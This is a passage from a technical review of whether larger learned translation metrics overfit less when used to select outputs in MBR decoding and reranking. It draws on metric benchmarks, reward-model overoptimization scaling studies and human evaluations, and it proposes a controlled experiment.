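Algharb stayed within one point of Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four versions of the experiment and scored higher than the human translation each time. Yolu and Laniqo, which also used MBR decoding, came last each time. Systems that use MBR decoding can therefore get excellent or poor results. The underlying models and their training probably matter more, and none of these rankings compares the same model with and without MBR decoding.

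Showing translators three versions together also made their scores more consistent. The average disagreement between two translators fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per passage fell by about 31%. This could make it cheaper to test for small improvements that Kovacs and colleagues might have missed. WMT has since adopted a contrastive evaluation, judging by the title of its 2026 findings as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026).

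Reliable human ratings may also be increasingly necessary. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the AI company Cohere, cites earlier research and the company's own tests in stating that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation. The developers used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. If the two metrics have become worse at distinguishing between good translations, they would also be less useful for choosing among a strong model's candidates.

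## The argument that larger metrics overfit less

MBR decoding overfits because its metric makes errors, so a metric that makes fewer errors should overfit less. Larger metrics tend to do better on standard tests, which makes size an obvious remedy. But the argument depends on three premises:

1. Larger metrics agree better with human ratings.
2. Better agreement on ordinary translations carries over to choosing among similar candidates for one input.
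3. Selection has more difficulty exploiting the errors that remain in larger metrics.

Research on translation metrics mostly tests whether they agree with human ratings. The best evidence for the rest of the argument comes from language-model judges and from reward models, which predict the response people would prefer and so serve the same purpose as a QE metric.

### Agreement with human ratings

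Guerreiro and colleagues trained two sizes of XCOMET on the same ratings, and Rei and colleagues did the same with three sizes of CometKiwi. The table shows how each metric's scores correlate with human ratings of individual translations. The two teams used different correlation measures, so the numbers are comparable only within a metric family.

| Metric | Parameters | Chinese to English | English to German | Average of all pairs tested |
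|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 3.5 billion | 0.399 | 0.414 | 0.420 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 10.7 billion | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
| CometKiwi, retrained | 0.55 billion | 0.448 | 0.422 | 0.529 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 3.5 billion | 0.469 | 0.422 | 0.537 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 10.7 billion | 0.476 | 0.443 | 0.555 |

Tripling the size of XCOMET raised its average correlation by only 0.012 and slightly lowered it for Chinese to English. It helped more with ranking whole translation systems, raising the share of pairs in the right order from 77.8% to 81.9%. But decoding compares individual translations, so the smaller improvement is the relevant one.

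Making CometKiwi twenty times larger raised its average by 0.026. Training data made a bigger difference. Retraining the 2022 model on more ratings, without making it larger, had already raised its average from 0.485 to 0.529. After the team tuned the two larger versions on new ratings for Indian languages, their averages were almost identical, at 0.574 and 0.575.

The encoders' pretraining may partly explain these small gains. According to *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (2021), the XL and XXL versions of XLM-R, which both metric families use, were pretrained on 0.5 trillion tokens, while the much smaller Large version was pretrained on 6 trillion. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving from XL to XXL improved XLM-R by 0.6 points. The same step improved mT5, a model family with more pretraining at those sizes, by 3 points.

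MetricX-23 builds on mT5, so it might benefit more from size. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) report in *MetricX-23* that performance improves significantly with the size of the pretrained model. *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (2021) found the same for an earlier generation of metrics, as long as the number of languages stayed fixed.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 metrics, including a version of MetricX with 12 billion parameters and another metric with 27 billion. Large language models were best at ranking translation systems, but the top three metrics for individual translations were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore. YiSi-1 and BERTScore both compare words using a pretrained encoder, and none of the three learned from human ratings.

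That test compared translations of the same source, as decoding does, so its result is a warning against choosing a metric by size. But the organisers call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They had deliberately chosen difficult source texts, with longer passages and a wider range of languages than in earlier years. The learned metrics may have done badly because the material was unfamiliar.

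Size therefore seems to improve agreement when everything else stays the same, but the gain for individual translations is small and sometimes absent.

### Choosing among candidates for one input

A metric can correlate well with human ratings overall and still be a poor guide for choosing among candidate translations. The overall correlation depends partly on how difficult the inputs are, and it rises if the metric scores translations of easy sentences higher than translations of hard ones. This doesn't help decoding, because all the candidates translate the same sentence.

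Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt was selected. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Selecting by score gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

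Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference labels, so little was left to distinguish responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 made this worse by using only about 20 different scores, which left two thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with two candidates, asking GPT-5 to compare the responses directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. Learned translation metrics give finer scores, so ties should matter less for them.

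Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The share of the possible gain is close to the correlation within a prompt, as the normal model used earlier for random error predicts.

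The table partly supports the argument for larger metrics, because judges with better overall agreement also made better choices. But it compares five very different models instead of several sizes of one model. Two other results show that overall agreement can improve without better choices. Rescaling the judges' scores to match the labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but hardly changed the gain from selection. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the good responses apart.

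Whether a larger metric leads to better choices depends on which errors it reduces. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, of which 0.19 is between candidates for the same input, as in Landesberg's labels. Suppose also that the metric has two independent errors, each with a variance of 0.5. One shifts the scores of all candidates for an input by the same amount, and the other differs between candidates.

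| Change to the metric | Overall correlation | Correlation within an input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Halve the variance of the shared error | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Halve the variance of the candidate-specific error | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Both improvements look the same in an overall correlation, but only the reduction in candidate-specific error helps decoding.

Experiments with MetricX-23 show that the two measures can diverge for translation metrics too. Juraska and colleagues trained one 3.7-billion-parameter version on raw human scores and another on scores adjusted for how strict each rater was. The adjustment raised the overall correlation from 0.435 to 0.471 for English to German and from 0.388 to 0.429 for Chinese to English. But the metric's accuracy at ordering translations of the same source fell slightly, by about 0.4 percentage points for both language pairs, so the higher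 correlation didn't bring better choices.

These tests may be easier than MBR decoding, because most of the competing outputs came from different systems. The closest test to decoding is a small pilot by Landesberg, in which one model generated all four responses to each of 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain and found the best response 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few prompts.

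### Errors that larger metrics inherit

Larger and smaller versions of a metric usually learn from the same ratings. Different metric families also share much of their data, since XCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX-23 all train on ratings from past WMT evaluations. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) also used past WMT ratings, together with artificial examples. If the ratings contain few examples of an error, a larger model has just as few to learn from, although it may generalise better from them.

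MetricX-23 learned to score an exact copy of the reference above a machine translation only when its training data included artificial examples. The model in these experiments had 3.7 billion parameters, so a metric of that size can still fail to learn something very simple if its training data do not cover it.

Other weaknesses persist. Larger versions of MetricX-24 had no less length bias than smaller ones. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that current metrics still overrated fluent text with irrelevant content and were unstable on very poor translations. These tests did not isolate the effect of size, but they covered metrics much larger than those of 2021.

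A larger metric could still give better outputs than a smaller one with the same bias, even if it selects outputs with the same error just as often. In the earlier example of an overrated error, raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.5 did not make flawed candidates win less often. But with 100 candidates it turned an average loss into a gain, because the metric scored everything else about the candidates more accurately.

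### Reward models of different sizes

The strongest evidence that size also makes a metric harder to exploit comes from reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality.

The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then ranked *n* responses from a language model, and the gold model scored the one the proxy ranked highest.

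As *n* grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team described the gold score with this formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

*R* is the improvement over an unselected response. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs away from the original model's. For best-of-*n* sampling, it depends only on *n*:

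$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The coefficient α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β determines how quickly the improvement slows and reverses. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Beyond twice that distance the gain is negative, which means selection is worse than taking a random response.

The team chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. β fell as proxies grew, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data, and interpret the lower β as greater robustness. This directly supports the claim that larger metrics are harder to exploit through selection.

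But size may matter only because it makes the proxy more accurate. The team suspected that proxies with the same error on held-out data would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. If only accuracy matters, the small difference in agreement between XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL suggests a small difference in robustness.

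The team also varied the size of the model that generated the responses. The larger model gained less from selection, but the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same. This fits the idea, discussed earlier, that a better translation model leaves less for selection to improve while the metric's errors remain.

An example from their paper shows both the problem and a weakness of the method. The question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose the answers:

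| Responses to choose from | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 responses, the proxy replaced the right answer with an absurd one. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. A larger proxy that learned to reproduce the gold model's scores, including its mistakes, would seem to overfit less in this experiment even if people saw no improvement. The proxies and the gold model also had the same architecture, which could make those scores easier to reproduce. The team acknowledges that correlation between reward models might limit how well the results transfer to real settings.

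### The amount of training data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the experiment with newer models and focuses on the amount of training data. Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of data, but found no clean relationship between it and the coefficients. The newer study's gold model has 70 billion parameters and belongs to a different model family from the proxies, which have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. This makes it less likely that a proxy does well just because it resembles the gold model.

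The team trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, the team recorded the highest average gold score across pool sizes. This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so extra data helped less and less. On that curve, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise the peak about a tenth as much as going from 600 to 300,000.

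They also derive a limit on the gain from selection:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here Δ is the gain in quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Selecting harder increases *K*, but this stops helping once ln(1 + 2*pM*) is the smaller term.

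This revises Gao and colleagues' account by explaining why quality at first grows with the square root of the divergence, and by making the useful amount of selection depend on how much information the training data contain. Under this limit, a larger proxy cannot make up for missing data.

However, that last conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about responses that were not in them. A translation metric is useful because it generalises to translations outside its training data, and a larger pretrained model may do this better. The limit therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from size.

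The experiments do not settle the question either. Aouad and colleagues used the larger proxies to check whether the same type of curve fits at every size. It did, explaining at least 97% of the variation when the labels had no noise. They did not derive a law for how the gain depends on size. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns.

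### Whether quality declines by 128 candidates

Reward-model studies often select from thousands of responses, while Kovacs and colleagues used 128 candidates for MBR decoding. With 128 candidates, the best-of-*n* formula gives a divergence of 3.86 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This is the upper limit for any method that outputs one of 128 independent samples, including MBR decoding.

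In Gao and colleagues' formula, quality peaks before 128 candidates if β is more than about a quarter of α. This ratio depends on the metric, and a translation metric may not have the same coefficients as a reward model. But the formula also shows how much a decline would matter. The last column below gives the gain from choosing among 128 candidates as a share of the highest possible gain, for different positions of the peak.

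| Candidates at which quality peaks | KL divergence at the peak | Gain from 128 candidates, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | −1% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 86% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 96% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 86% |

Even if quality peaked at 20 candidates, choosing among 128 would keep 86% of the peak gain over a random sample. The chosen output would be worse than a random sample only if quality peaked at about six candidates or fewer. Greedy decoding usually beats a random sample, so the chosen output could be worse than greedy decoding with much less overfitting, as it was in the human evaluation of MetricX-QE.

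With 128 candidates, a larger metric would help more by ranking ordinary candidates better than by resisting extreme selection. The predicted gain is 1.96α − 3.86β, and whenever that is positive, increasing α by 10% adds more than reducing β by 10%. The most direct evidence for the argument, that β falls as reward models get larger, therefore matters less here than it would with thousands of candidates.

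An earlier decline is possible if a metric's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more selection lowers true quality while the proxy score continues to rise. They prove that, under common assumptions, average quality under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover.

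To test this, they altered a proxy so that it ranked responses correctly except among its highest scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. With only the top 5% affected, a less aggressive selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n*, starting from about 50 responses.

A simplified example shows how the threshold depends on the size of the affected group. Suppose quality rises linearly with a candidate's percentile on the metric, then falls at the same rate within the top group. If that group is the top 5%, average quality peaks at 32 candidates. If it is the top 1%, the peak is at about 166, more than the 128 used in the human evaluation. A larger metric would therefore avoid a decline at 128 candidates if it shrank this group enough. With the top 5% affected, though, average quality falls only from 0.919 at 32 candidates to 0.908 at 128, compared with about 0.50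 for a random candidate.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained proxies with 44 million parameters. With some, the gold model's score peaked and then declined, while others disagreed with the gold model so much that any selection did harm. These proxies are less than a tenth of the size of CometKiwi-22, and some were trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. The results therefore show that weak metrics can fail in these ways, but not that current translation metrics usually do.

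### From reward models to MBR decoding

Translation metrics also cover a narrower range of sizes than the reward models did. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy was a thousand times the size of their smallest. If the coefficients kept changing with the logarithm of size well beyond that largest proxy, going from 0.55 to 10.7 billion parameters would produce about 43% of the change they measured, and going from 3.5 to 10.7 billion would produce about 16%.

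The results should transfer best to QE reranking. MBR decoding averages over pseudo-references, which already removes some of the metric's error. A small metric may therefore be harder to exploit in MBR decoding, which would leave less for a larger metric to improve.

Pseudo-references also introduce errors that the reward-model experiments did not include. If most pseudo-references contain the same mistranslation, a larger metric may detect more reliably that a correct candidate differs from them, and so score it lower. A metric that also takes the source as input could counteract this, but only if the source affects the score enough to outweigh the agreement among the pseudo-references.

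## Small and large metrics compared in decoding

The most direct test of the argument would be to decode with two sizes of the same metric, keep everything else the same, and have people rate the outputs. A limited literature search found no study that does this, and no researcher who states outright that larger metrics overfit less. Most comparisons change the metric's design and training data along with its size. For instance, Soetedjo and colleagues used five utility metrics, but no two are versions of the same metric. The available evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

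### Automatic scores for two sizes of one metric

Kovacs and colleagues decoded with the XL and XXL versions of both XCOMET and CometKiwi, which have 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, and report how each metric's selections score on the others. The XCOMET-XL score rises by 7.2 points over greedy decoding when XCOMET-XL selects the outputs, and by 2.6 points when XCOMET-XXL selects them. The second gain is 36% of the first. The table gives this share for each pair of selecting and evaluating metrics, with the evaluating metrics in the columns.

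| Selected by | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | XCOMET-XL | CometKiwi-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL | 100% | 46% | 36% | 26% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 57% | 100% | 36% | 48% |
| XCOMET-XL | 54% | 39% | 100% | 50% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 36% | 52% | 51% | 100% |

When each version of XCOMET scored the other's selections, the smaller version's selections achieved 54% of the larger version's gain, and the larger version's selections achieved 36% of the smaller version's gain. If larger metrics overfitted less, the larger version's selections should have achieved the higher percentage. The corresponding figures for CometKiwi are 52% and 48%, which are too close to matter.

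The difference for XCOMET may be due only to the baseline. In the normal model used earlier, selecting with either of two metrics raises the other by the same number of standard deviations above the average candidate. But these shares are measured from greedy decoding, and the greedy output may be further above average on one metric than on the other. For example, if the two metrics' scores had a correlation of 0.6, a greedy output 1.0 standard deviation above the average sample on XCOMET-XL and 0.3 on XCOMET-XXL would produce both percentages. Scores for random samples are needed to check this, but the published averages do not include them.

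Metrics from different families agree more when they are the same size. XCOMET-XXL's selections achieved 46% of CometKiwi-XXL's gain but only 26% of CometKiwi-XL's, and the other three rows show the same pattern. This is probably because both families build on the same pretrained encoder at each size, so they may inherit some of the same errors. A high score from one XXL metric is therefore weak evidence that selections made with another XXL metric are good.

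Shared training data can have a similar effect. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) notes that BLEURT and an earlier version of COMET learned from the same human ratings, so their scores may be highly correlated. No learned metric in these comparisons is fully independent, but MetricX, BLEURT and chrF at least do not use the XL or XXL encoders. Lower is better for MetricX:

| Selected by | Parameters | MetricX | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
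|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | – | 1.58 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.55 billion | 1.57 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 51.9 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 3.5 billion | 1.46 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 51.7 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 10.7 billion | 1.43 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| XCOMET-XL | 3.5 billion | 1.38 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 51.9 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 10.7 billion | 1.25 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |

MetricX, itself a large metric, scored the selections better each time the selecting metric got larger. COMET-22 and BLEURT scored XCOMET-XL's selections above XCOMET-XXL's and gave nearly the same scores to the selections of all three CometKiwi versions. Wording could again explain the disagreement, since XCOMET-XXL's selections overlap least with the human references. The CometKiwi series also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the developers added training data between the 2022 version and the larger ones.

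### Human ratings of selections by COMET-22 and XCOMET-XXL

The human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues included outputs selected with COMET-22, which is probably about a twentieth of XCOMET-XXL's size, for two language pairs. The table compares MQM error scores for outputs selected with each metric, where lower is better. The COMET-22 totals are approximate and combine the scores for each type of text in the proportions implied by the other methods' totals.

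| Text | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.99 | 2.52 |
| English to German, user reviews | 3.90 | 3.11 |
| English to German, Mastodon posts | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| English to German, speech transcripts | 2.97 | 5.43 |
| **English to German, all** | 2.08 | 2.74 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.36 | 3.83 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 2.01 | 2.28 |
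| **Chinese to English, all** | 2.65 | 3.04 |

Translations chosen with COMET-22 had fewer errors in six of the seven types of text. Among the five metrics whose translations raters judged in both language pairs, COMET-22 had the lowest total in each, and for German it scored slightly better than greedy decoding (2.22). Most of its advantage over XCOMET-XXL was in accuracy errors, which metric-based selection tends to increase.

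A lead in six of the seven types of text is not strong evidence by itself, because if the two metrics were equally good, one of them would lead in at least six about one time in eight. The overall differences are more informative. XCOMET-XXL lost to greedy decoding by 0.48 points for Chinese to English, which was significant, and by 0.52 points for English to German, which was not. These results imply a standard error of about 0.25 points for 400 passages. If the comparison with COMET-22 is equally noisy, the German difference of 0.66 points is probably real, while the Chinese difference of 0.39 could be chance. However, about 70% of the German difference comes from speech transcripts, which make up about a fifth of the passages.

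The two metrics differ in size, training tasks and the amount of text used to pretrain their encoders. COMET-22's selections also stayed much closer to greedy decoding on chrF, which may have left fewer chances to make translations worse where the greedy outputs were already good. The ratings therefore show that a larger metric can select worse translations than a smaller one, but not that its size is the reason.

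### Agreement between metrics and raters

Raters did not judge any outputs selected with the XL versions alone. But both sizes of XCOMET and CometKiwi have the same kind of agreement scores mentioned earlier for BLEURT and MetricX, where 1 is perfect. XCOMET's scores again use pseudo-references. The last column gives the average score for Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam.

| Metric | Chinese to English | English to German | Other four pairs |
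|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XL | 0.336 | 0.134 | 0.150 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.275 | 0.111 | 0.146 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.274 | 0.107 | 0.118 |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.281 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.264 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

The XL versions seem better than the XXL versions, but the choice of rated outputs distorts the comparison. For Chinese to English and English to German, the raters judged outputs that the XXL versions had selected. Selection inflates the XXL scores of these outputs, which lowers the XXL versions' agreement with the raters. The XL versions do not have this disadvantage, because none of the outputs was selected by them alone. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their sample.

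In the other four language pairs, neither family was used to select any of the rated outputs, and the XL versions' lead almost disappears, as expected if the distortion caused most of that lead. But these pairs also involve different languages and texts, so the comparison is imperfect. On this evidence, the two sizes rank these translations about equally well. Even CometKiwi-22 agreed with the raters better than CometKiwi-XXL did in five of the six pairs. Its average is low because of Hausa, where it scored only 0.032 against CometKiwi-XXL's 0.115.

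Newer data don't have this distortion. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) used human scores from WMT25 to test how well metrics rank eight translations of the same paragraph. Agreement is again on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other columns show how often the metric's top choice was the best translation. A random choice would be the best translation 12.5% of the time.

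| Metric | Agreement, Chinese | Agreement, Russian | Best found, Chinese | Best found, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.016 | 0.049 | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.052 | 0.086 | 14.1% | – |
| MetricX-24-XL | 0.049 | 0.063 | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.023 | 0.064 | 18.2% | 17.5% |

CometKiwi's agreement improved with size for Russian, and the XXL version was also best for Chinese. MetricX-24's agreement showed no such trend. Its larger version found the best translation more often in both languages, but with about 200 paragraphs per language, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. All the metrics did so poorly that the differences between sizes have little practical importance here. Language models that compared two translations at a time reached agreements of 0.10 to 0.23 for Chinese and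 0.16 to 0.31 for Russian.

The translations in this test came from up to 18 systems, including some of the strongest available. Candidates from one model may differ less from each other, which could make them even harder to rank.

### Language-model judges of different sizes

The results most favourable to larger metrics come from instruction following. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used language-model judges as utility metrics and tested three of them in two sizes. Five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each generated 30 candidate answers per question. The researchers used the judges to select an answer by either best-of-*n* or MBR decoding. GPT-4o then scored the selected answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The table shows the average improvement over greedy decoding.

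| Judge | Best-of-*n*, smaller | Best-of-*n*, larger | MBR, smaller | MBR, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B and 8x7B) | +0.13 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM (7B and 33B) | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B and 70B) | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.28 | +0.41 |

With MBR decoding, the larger judge did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of judge and generating model, but with best-of-*n* it did better in only eight. The reward-model experiments would suggest the opposite pattern.

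The judges' scales may partly explain this. Prometheus, for example, scores each answer from 1 to 5, so many of the 30 candidates probably tie in best-of-*n*. A larger judge doesn't help if both sizes give the best answers the same score. MBR decoding averages many comparisons, which separates the candidates more finely. The team offers two other reasons why MBR decoding did better overall: the judges may be poor at scoring without a reference, and averaging reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

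The paper does not report the judges' own scores for the selected answers, so the experiment did not measure overfitting directly. But better answers from the same candidates would usually mean less overfitting, because in the normal model every metric's own score rises by the same amount.

The main uncertainty is whether GPT-4o measured quality correctly. Larger judges may agree with GPT-4o more often than smaller ones do, including when it is wrong. The team checked GPT-4o's scores against human judgements in a separate study, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. In the translation experiment by Pombal and colleagues, selecting with Prometheus 2 lowered scores on every translation metric.

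Other results from the same experiments show that a model's size matters less than what it has learned to measure. SFR-Embedder, a neural network used to score how similar texts are in meaning, lowered the average win rate by 1.4 percentage points on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval. ROUGE, which only counts shared words and has no trained parameters, raised it by 1.3 points.

*Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024), which covers text simplification, code generation and translation, is less useful for this question. Heineman, Dou and Xu gave the model many differently worded prompts to obtain more varied candidates. They report that this improved scores across metrics even when only one metric was used for selection. However, they measured the difference between candidate pools generated with and without the extra prompts. Decoding could overfit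 badly to a metric in both pools, and the comparison would still show no gain on that metric if its scores benefited equally from each. In their main simplification results, the metric LENS was also used both to select and to evaluate the outputs.

### A small metric with many candidates

If small metrics were very easy to exploit, selecting from a thousand candidates should produce poor translations. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) used CometKiwi-22 for every selection, from up to 1,024 samples. Four bilingual annotators rated translations of 50 English passages into Japanese from 0 to 100. The human translation averaged 73.5.

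| Size of translation model | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | +16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | +22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | +9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | +5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | +5.2 |

The small metric improved the output of every model, even though the selection was far more aggressive than in the study by Kovacs and colleagues. But the baseline was a single random sample, so the gain for the largest model could shrink or disappear against greedy decoding. The annotators also rated only the two extremes, so the ratings don't show whether quality peaked in between.

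Judging by the automatic scores, much of the benefit seems to have come from the first eight candidates. For English to Chinese with the 72-billion-parameter model, going from one candidate to eight raised XCOMET by 2.1 points and Remedy, a metric from outside the COMET family, by 0.63. Going from eight to 1,024 raised XCOMET by another 1.4 points but Remedy by only 0.08. Part of XCOMET's later gain is therefore probably due to bias that it shares with CometKiwi.

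When CometKiwi-22 was used to select Icelandic translations, chrF++ fell substantially as the number of candidates grew for all but the largest translation model, because the selected outputs contained more and more text in other languages, especially Chinese. In one example, the highest-scoring of four candidates was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.31, while the highest-scoring of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. CometKiwi's input is only the source and the translation, which doesn't specify the target language.

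A larger version of CometKiwi receives the same two texts and might well make the same mistake. References did not solve the problem either, since average scores on Remedy, MetricX and XCOMET all kept rising with the number of candidates, even though these metrics had Icelandic references. This error is more serious than a small preference for fluent wording, and training on a few thousand Icelandic examples with translations in the wrong language might do more to correct it than adding billions of parameters.

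Tan and colleagues also compared training with a larger metric to selecting outputs with a smaller one. They reproduced MT-Zero-R1, a method that trains a translation model to maximise a metric, using CometKiwi-XL as the metric. For English to Chinese, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored lower than the untrained one on all five metrics they report, including BLEU (22.9 against 30.4). Selecting the best of eight outputs from the untrained model with CometKiwi-22 improved all five scores. Training optimises a metric more strongly than this selection does, and using a metric more than six times as large did not prevent the drop in scores.

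CometKiwi-XL gave better results in reranking. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite its translation repeatedly and used CometKiwi-XL to select one of 30 versions. Averaged over five languages, annotators preferred the selected version to the first for accuracy, fluency and style. But they also preferred the second version, which was not chosen by the metric, to the first, so the rewriting explains at least part of the improvement.

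### An experiment that would settle the question

An experiment would need to change the metric's size without changing anything else, and to rely on people for the evaluation:

1. Train one metric in at least four sizes, from about 0.3 to 10 billion parameters. Use the same design, the same human ratings and encoders pretrained on the same amount of text. Train several copies of each size, because two copies of the same size will also make different selections.
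2. Draw 1,024 samples per passage from one strong translation model, and let every metric select from the same 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 candidates. Use both QE reranking and MBR decoding, with one fixed set of pseudo-references for the latter.
3. Ask professional translators to rate the selected outputs, the greedy output and a few random candidates, without knowing which is which.
4. Compare the sizes by the quality of their selections, and by how far the metric's own score overstates the improvement.

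Keeping the candidates fixed is particularly important. When Freitag and colleagues combined samples from a weak and a strong model, the weak model's samples lowered the BLEURT score more as candidates than as pseudo-references. The random candidates are needed to measure how much quality varies and to estimate each metric's accuracy without distortion from selection.

Collecting ratings would be the main cost. If the ratings were as noisy as those by Kovacs and colleagues, it would take about 800 passages to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 MQM points between two metric sizes, and about 4,900 to detect a difference of 0.2 points. Passages for which both sizes select the same output need no new ratings, which could reduce the cost considerably.

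The practical claim would be confirmed if larger versions selected better translations at every pool size. If the quality of those translations also peaked at a larger pool size, larger versions would be harder to exploit. A further experiment could test whether size matters apart from accuracy by training a large version on fewer ratings, until it ranks random candidates only as well as a small version does. If the two then selected equally good translations, developers could get the same benefit from any improvement in accuracy, whether or not it came from size.

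A smaller study could start with the passages Kovacs and colleagues used. Raters would compare translations selected with XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL side by side, and do the same for the two sizes of CometKiwi. Differences in encoder pretraining would remain, but direct human ratings would replace the indirect comparisons above.

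## Remedies other than a larger metric

Some remedies change which candidate the system outputs, while others correct just the scores that developers use to evaluate the outputs. Only the first kind can give users better translations. The remedy with the strongest evidence from human evaluation combines several existing metrics.

### Averaging ranks over several metrics

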